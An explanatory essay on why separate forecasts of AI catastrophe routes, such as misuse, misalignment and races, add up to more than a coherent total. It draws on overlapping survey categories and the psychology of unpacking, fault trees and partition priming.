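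In September 2023 the forecast chances of catastrophe by 2100 were 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war, 1.52% for biotechnology, 1.52% for other risks, 0.62% for natural pandemics, 0.02% for nanotechnology and 0.00% for climate change. These add up to 12.7%, and the total is 12.2% if the causes are independent. The creator of the series published them with a total of about 17%, which supposedly assumed independence, and a total of about 1.9% for near extinction. The 1.9% can't be right, because the near-extinction figure for AI alone was 3.39%. That figure had been 1.56% in June 2022, so the creator probably updated the table and forgot to update the totals. The table's near-extinction figures add up to about 3.7%, and assuming independence barely changes that total.

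Correcting these figures for independent overlap changes the total for catastrophe by only half a percentage point. The choice of forecasts matters much more. The two Metaculus forecasts behind the essay about loss of control implied 17% for AI alone, nearly three times the 6.16% here. The forecasts date from different times, and the September 2023 figures also give more weight to forecasters with good track records.

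In 2022 a reader noticed that the separate risks added up to about 14%, close to the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, and asked whether this implied almost no chance of a catastrophe from an unknown cause. The close match doesn't imply that, partly because different people answered each question. Also, a future with two separate catastrophes by 2100 can count toward both risks but only once toward the total, so the sum could equal the total even if unknown causes accounted for some of the catastrophes.

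The conditional questions should be easier to check, since they assume a catastrophe has happened and divide the probability among its possible causes. At one point, forecasters gave AI 34%, nuclear war 30%, bioengineering 27%, other risks 21%, natural pandemics 11%, climate change 6% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 132%, or 105% without bioengineering.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the rules allow a catastrophe to have more than one cause. If only the main cause counts, the shares must add up to 100%, because "other risks" covers everything the named causes leave out. If every contributing cause counts, 132% is possible and would mean that the average catastrophe has 1.32 of the listed causes. The questions are about catastrophes "due to" something, and in ordinary English that phrase doesn't exclude a second cause. For example, a catastrophe from a nuclear war started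 by an AI system would be due to both AI and nuclear weapons.

Even if the rules allow several causes, a total of 132% would be weak evidence that forecasters expect that much overlap. The AI question has answers from 468 forecasters, while the question about "other risks" that Tamay (2021) wrote for the *Ragnarök Question Series* has answers from only 33. Each published figure also summarizes many answers, so the total depends on whether someone adds medians or means. When Tamay checked the AI question earlier, the median was 35% and the mean was 40.2%.

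In the latest readings, AI is at 25%, other risks at 20.6%, climate change at 10% and natural pandemics at 9%, for a total of about 65%. If nuclear war, bioengineering and nanotechnology still total 60%, as they did before, the shares add up to about 125%. Scaling them down to 100%, as someone who believes only one cause can count might do, would put AI at about 20%. If the rules allow several causes, this would wrongly reduce a figure that was already correct.

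### Assuming that a catastrophe has happened

In their 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also asked what kind of scenario respondents would expect if AI did lead to an existential catastrophe. This separates disagreements about the size of the risk from disagreements about its source. Two respondents can agree that there is a 30% chance misuse would be the cause of an AI catastrophe, even if one gives such a catastrophe a 50% chance and the other 2%.

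The same answer then implies very different route probabilities, 15% for the pessimist and 0.6% for the optimist. A conditional answer has to be multiplied by that person's total probability of catastrophe before it can be added to an ordinary risk estimate. Multiplying the average conditional answer by the average total can also give the wrong result, for instance if the people who expect misuse also think catastrophe is unlikely.

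The survey defined an AI catastrophe unusually broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Suppose an engineered pandemic kills everyone, but AI could have produced a vaccine in time if governments had not banned its use in medicine. The extinction would meet the definition even though AI did not cause the pandemic.

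One commenter objected that this definition combined the risk of using too much AI with the risk of using too little. One of the researchers defended combining them, because different decisions about AI could have prevented the catastrophe in both cases, but admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. When risks are added, the definition creates a large overlap between AI risk and the risk of everything that AI might have prevented. The pandemic in the example would also be counted in any ordinary estimate of pandemic risk.

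### Twenty-four risks in one panel

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a more recent panel of 272 experts about 24 AI risks whose categories overlap. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Following the Delphi method, the experts saw a summary of everyone's answers after each of the first two rounds and could revise their own.

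For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five mutually exclusive levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The points for a single risk therefore always add up to 100%. Because more than one risk can occur, the points given to the catastrophic level can add up to more than 100% across risks.

They add up to far more. If governments and organisations take no additional measures, the panel's mean chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five that the panel rated most severe were:

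| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

These five add up to about 90%. Another 13 risks have at least 10% each and the remaining six have more than 5% each, so the sum for all 24 is about 250% or more. Even in a second scenario, in which governments and organisations take practical and affordable measures, the sum is above 150%.

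The estimates add up to 250%, but the probability of at least one of these catastrophes cannot exceed 100%. If the estimates are right, futures with at least one of the listed catastrophes therefore have an average of at least two and a half of them. The probability of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk, or as high as 100%. If the risks are assumed to be independent, it is at least 93%, which would make an AI catastrophe by 2030 almost certain.

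Saeri and colleagues warn against that conclusion. They did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophic outcome, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. They also acknowledge that some categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI systems can do, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. An AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Misalignment is also listed separately, at about 17%, so a misaligned system that used a dangerous capability could count under both misalignment and "Dangerous capabilities", even with no human attacker.

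"Competitive dynamics" differs from the other items because it describes companies or countries racing to develop AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. A race can kill a million people only by leading to something like an accident, a cyberattack or a misaligned system, and most of those are already elsewhere on the list. The 16.6% may therefore consist mostly of catastrophes that also count under another heading.

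The threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that several catastrophes could also happen separately. More than a million deaths would count, as would losses of more than $100 billion or a comparable harm to something like democracy. Fraud could cause losses that large in 2027, and a cyberattack could do so again in 2029. The XPT instead required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Its AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%.

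Saeri and colleagues published means, so adding them wouldn't cause the problem that medians do if every expert had answered every question. But the experts estimated only the risks they knew about, and each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. In that case many of the 24 figures could be too high, which would inflate their sum in addition to the double counting from overlaps.

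Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five percentages without the warning about combining them. Its opening sentence gives one-in-five odds that AI will either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that might kill millions of people. This seems to merge the two highest risks on the list. Taken literally, the sentence gives the chance that at least one of them happens. That chance is between 21.5% and 42.5%, and "one in five" is right only if nearly every case of one is also a case of the other. The percentages also include outcomes in which nobody dies but financial losses exceed $100 billion.

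### Choosing one main cause

Another way to prevent double counting is to ask for a single total and then make each respondent choose one main cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, did this with 241 language models. Each model estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, then chose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. The average estimate was 10.2%. Of the answers on primary cause, 88% named rogue AI, 10% an AI race, 1% organisational failures and almost none malicious use.

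Multiplying 10.2% by 88% to report a 9% risk from rogue AI would be a mistake. The 88% is a share of answers, and it doesn't reflect the probability each model gave to each cause. If every model gave rogue AI a 51% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe and an AI race a 49% chance, all of them would choose rogue AI. The survey would then show 100% for rogue AI and 0% for the race, even though the models rated the two almost equally likely. Asking each model to divide 100 points among the causes would have avoided this.

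The four causes also overlap, and Kauk tells the models in the instructions that they can interact. Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent is an example of malicious use, but such an agent also fits the description of rogue AI. Theft of an AI system by malicious people counts as an organisational failure, even though the thieves might then misuse it. War has no category of its own and appears as an example of what an AI race could lead to. For a forecast in which every catastrophe starts with terrorists releasing an uncontrollable agent, either malicious use or rogue AI would be a reasonable choice. So the near-zero share for malicious use doesn't mean that it plays no part in the catastrophes the models forecast.

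The choice wasn't very stable either. Kauk asked each model the same question five times at each of its reasoning settings, and in 28% of these sets the model did not name the same cause every time. Kauk also doubts that the answers are independent judgments, because the models probably learned from published surveys and other human writing about AI risk. The models' agreement on rogue AI may therefore reflect which route people write about most.

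## How the way a list is drawn up shifts the total

A total can be wrong even when it counts every future once, because people's estimates depend on how a question describes the outcomes. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes:

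| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Only one of the four fates can happen to the patient, so overlap can't explain the 64 percentage points above 100. Specialists who each estimate one route to AI catastrophe are in much the same position as these physicians. When their estimates add up to too high a total, overlap may be only part of the reason.

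### Why the parts exceed the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their study of causes of death, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this kind of listing "unpacking". It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make those they already knew about seem more important.

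People might also take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had each person treat the final digit of their own phone number as a number of children, and guess what share of couples have exactly that many. The digit gave no hint about how many children couples have, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In support theory, the judged probability of a description is the support for it (how strong the evidence for it seems) divided by that support plus the support for the alternative. If "an AI catastrophe" gets a support of 10 and "no AI catastrophe" gets 90, the judged probability is 10%. Three mutually exclusive cases that together cover the same catastrophes might get supports of 8, 5 and 4, because each brings its own details to mind. Someone who judges "one of these three" will then say 17 ÷ (17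 + 90), or about 16%. If three people each judge one case against a vague alternative that still gets 90, they will say 8.2%, 5.3% and 4.3%, which add up to nearly 18%. The total rises even though the evidence is the same and the cases do not overlap.

This doesn't mean that people exaggerate every probability they are asked to estimate. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students in Toronto about the same heart patient, half put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% on average, and the other half put his chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%. By the same logic, estimates of the chance of any AI catastrophe and the chance of none should add up to about 100%, even if they come from different people.

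*Support Theory* reports a larger excess when the evidence is compatible with several of the possibilities. Much of the evidence about AI is compatible with several routes to catastrophe. A much more capable model, for instance, makes misalignment, misuse and a war over AI all easier to imagine. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, which is a reason to ask how many of 1,000 futures include a given event.

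### When more detail lowers an estimate

Later experiments show that unpacking can also lower an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski asked 162 students to judge probabilities from short descriptions. One described a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, and others how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets". Across the items, the average estimate was 56.2 without an example, 57.3 with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an untypical one such as horses.

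Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, also found in six studies that detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when the details already come easily to mind. They think a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

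So a question about "an AI catastrophe caused by a failure of air traffic control or in any other way" might get a lower answer than a question about "an AI catastrophe". But these experiments mostly compare two wordings of a single question, so they are less relevant to someone who asks about each route separately and adds the answers, as in the heart attack study. Separate answers can also add up to too little. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions under which people's estimates for a complete set of exclusive cases add up to less than 100%.

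### What a short list leaves out

Short lists cause a different problem, because people can underestimate the causes left out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group of experienced mechanics saw seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 cars that would not start belonged under each. A second group saw a tree without three of the branches. The missing faults now belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics did not increase that category by enough.

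Redelmeier and colleagues found the same thing among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that added appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, got 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The effect appeared even though the doctors knew that their figures should add up to 100%.

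The effect of leaving a route to AI catastrophe off the list depends on what respondents are estimating. Suppose someone would give gradual loss of control a 3% chance if it were on the list, but gives only 1% to "other" when the list includes just misalignment, misuse and war. If respondents are estimating the chance of each kind of catastrophe, the total is 2 percentage points too low. If they are told to assume a catastrophe and estimate each route's share, the shares must still add up to 100%, so the named routes get shares that are too large.

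Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the low estimates of "all other": people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree they were given. All three could apply to lists of AI risks. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

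### A pull towards equal shares

The number of categories matters too. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen report five studies in which people's estimates leaned towards giving every category the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

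Suppose an estimator's considered view is that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 15.5%, but each answer is a mixture of four fifths considered view and one fifth equal shares. The weights are invented, but they show how the reported total would depend on the categories:

| Categories offered | Catastrophe's equal share | Reported chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 22.4% |
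| Three kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 75% | 27.4% |
| Seven kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 87.5% | 29.9% |
| Catastrophe, four ways of avoiding it | 20% | 16.4% |

All four lists are valid partitions. Dividing catastrophe into more categories raises the total, and dividing survival into more categories lowers it. A researcher who lists seven kinds of disaster and groups everything else into one category therefore raises the total, probably without meaning to.

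The wording of a single question can have a similar effect. People who ask whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, while people who ask which day will be the hottest may think of seven. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that brought the other candidates to mind. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. Their results mostly confirmed the effect, but it was weaker and depended more on context. They found no consistent support for it in one of the weather-style questions or in a study where people chose between bets.

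### Underestimating "at least one"

Asking directly for the total avoids the errors described so far, which arise in estimates for separate cases, but it can introduce another. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a combination of such events. They treated the probability of the combination as too close to the probability of its parts, so they underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen and overestimated the chance that all of them would.

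For example, if one marble in ten in a bag is red, someone who draws seven times, putting the marble back each time, has a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble. This is more likely than getting heads on a coin toss, but it seems less likely to someone thinking of the 10% chance on each draw.

People may well guess much too low when they directly estimate the total for ten unlikely routes, and they may guess too high when they estimate the chance of one long route. If a route needs six conditions and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is only 26%. Together, these errors could make the sum of the route estimates exceed the direct estimate of the total even if no routes overlap.

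Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a more extreme error. People very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which is impossible. Their answers looked like an average of the two probabilities. Someone who thinks this way, and who considers war the less likely route, would give catastrophe from "misalignment or war" a lower probability than catastrophe from misalignment alone.

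The experiments don't provide a basis for adding these effects up and correcting for them. The experiments measure different things in different tasks, and the size and even the direction of an effect can change with the examples and the respondents' knowledge. Unpacking, short lists and equal shares could also all contribute to the same gap between two answers, so subtracting a separate correction for each might correct the same error more than once.

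### What comparison events did to estimates of AI risk

One experiment tested how the way people are asked about AI risk affects their answers. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside its tournament. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, and asked again.

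| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | Without comparison events | With comparison events |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, whereas double counting made the sum only about 29% too high in the thousand invented futures. AI's median as a fraction of the total changed much less than the estimate did, rising from two fifths to half, so people's views of how AI compares with other dangers may be more stable than the probabilities they give.

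Karger thinks most people have little sense of the difference between 1% and one in a million, so giving them other events for comparison could make their answers more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez first estimated an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000.

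But comparison events can also anchor people's estimates. When the researchers removed the least likely event from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. As of the interview, the institute had not tried the method on superforecasters or experts, so the result doesn't show that their estimates would fall in the same way.

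### New evidence or only new wording

Critics of long lists of AI risks object that a list can raise the total without adding any evidence. The heart attack study supports this objection. Physicians already know that a patient might live for between one and ten years, so naming that outcome can only have drawn their attention to it. A list of vivid routes to catastrophe could likewise draw readers' attention to routes they already know. Such a list could also affect decisions. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case of fever and headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% if it also named four others.

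Defenders of longer lists reply that people asked a single question overlook dangers they would take seriously if they thought of them. The Stanford study gives this some support, because a doctor who forgets appendicitis makes a worse estimate, and a longer list helps to correct it. Listing Dung's multipolar future similarly reminds people of a way humanity could survive.

Which side is right about a list depends on whether its entries are new to the person answering. An alignment researcher will already have thought of "misalignment" but might have left out "gradual loss of control". Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. An estimator who describes five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe should therefore describe the ways of avoiding one in as much detail.

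### Comparing a direct total with a partition

An estimator can check for these effects by estimating the chance of any AI catastrophe twice. The first time, they estimate it directly and write it down. The second time, preferably on another day, they divide all the possibilities into outcomes that don't overlap, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of the catastrophic ones.

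Suppose the direct answer is 10% and the cells add up to 18%. Averaging the two would hide the reason for the gap, so the estimator should look for it first. Perhaps 3 percentage points are for a gradual loss of control that the estimator hadn't considered on the first day, which is a good reason to raise the direct answer to 13%. Perhaps another 6 points come from four mixed cells that each got 1.5% because zero seemed too low. If the estimator can't justify more than 2% for those four together, the sum of the cells falls to 14%, one point above the revised direct answer.

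The merged figure isn't automatically better than the four separate ones, because a vague category can lead the estimator to overlook real cases. The estimator should try to describe a plausible catastrophe for each cell and check whether the 2% included it. Repeating the estimate with survival divided into several cells also helps, because if the total falls sharply, it probably depended heavily on how the list was drawn up.

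A person who answers more than one version may remember the first answer and adjust the cells to match it. A survey can avoid this by randomly assigning each person a direct question, a short list or a long list, as the medical studies did. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average totals between large enough groups comes from the way the survey asked.
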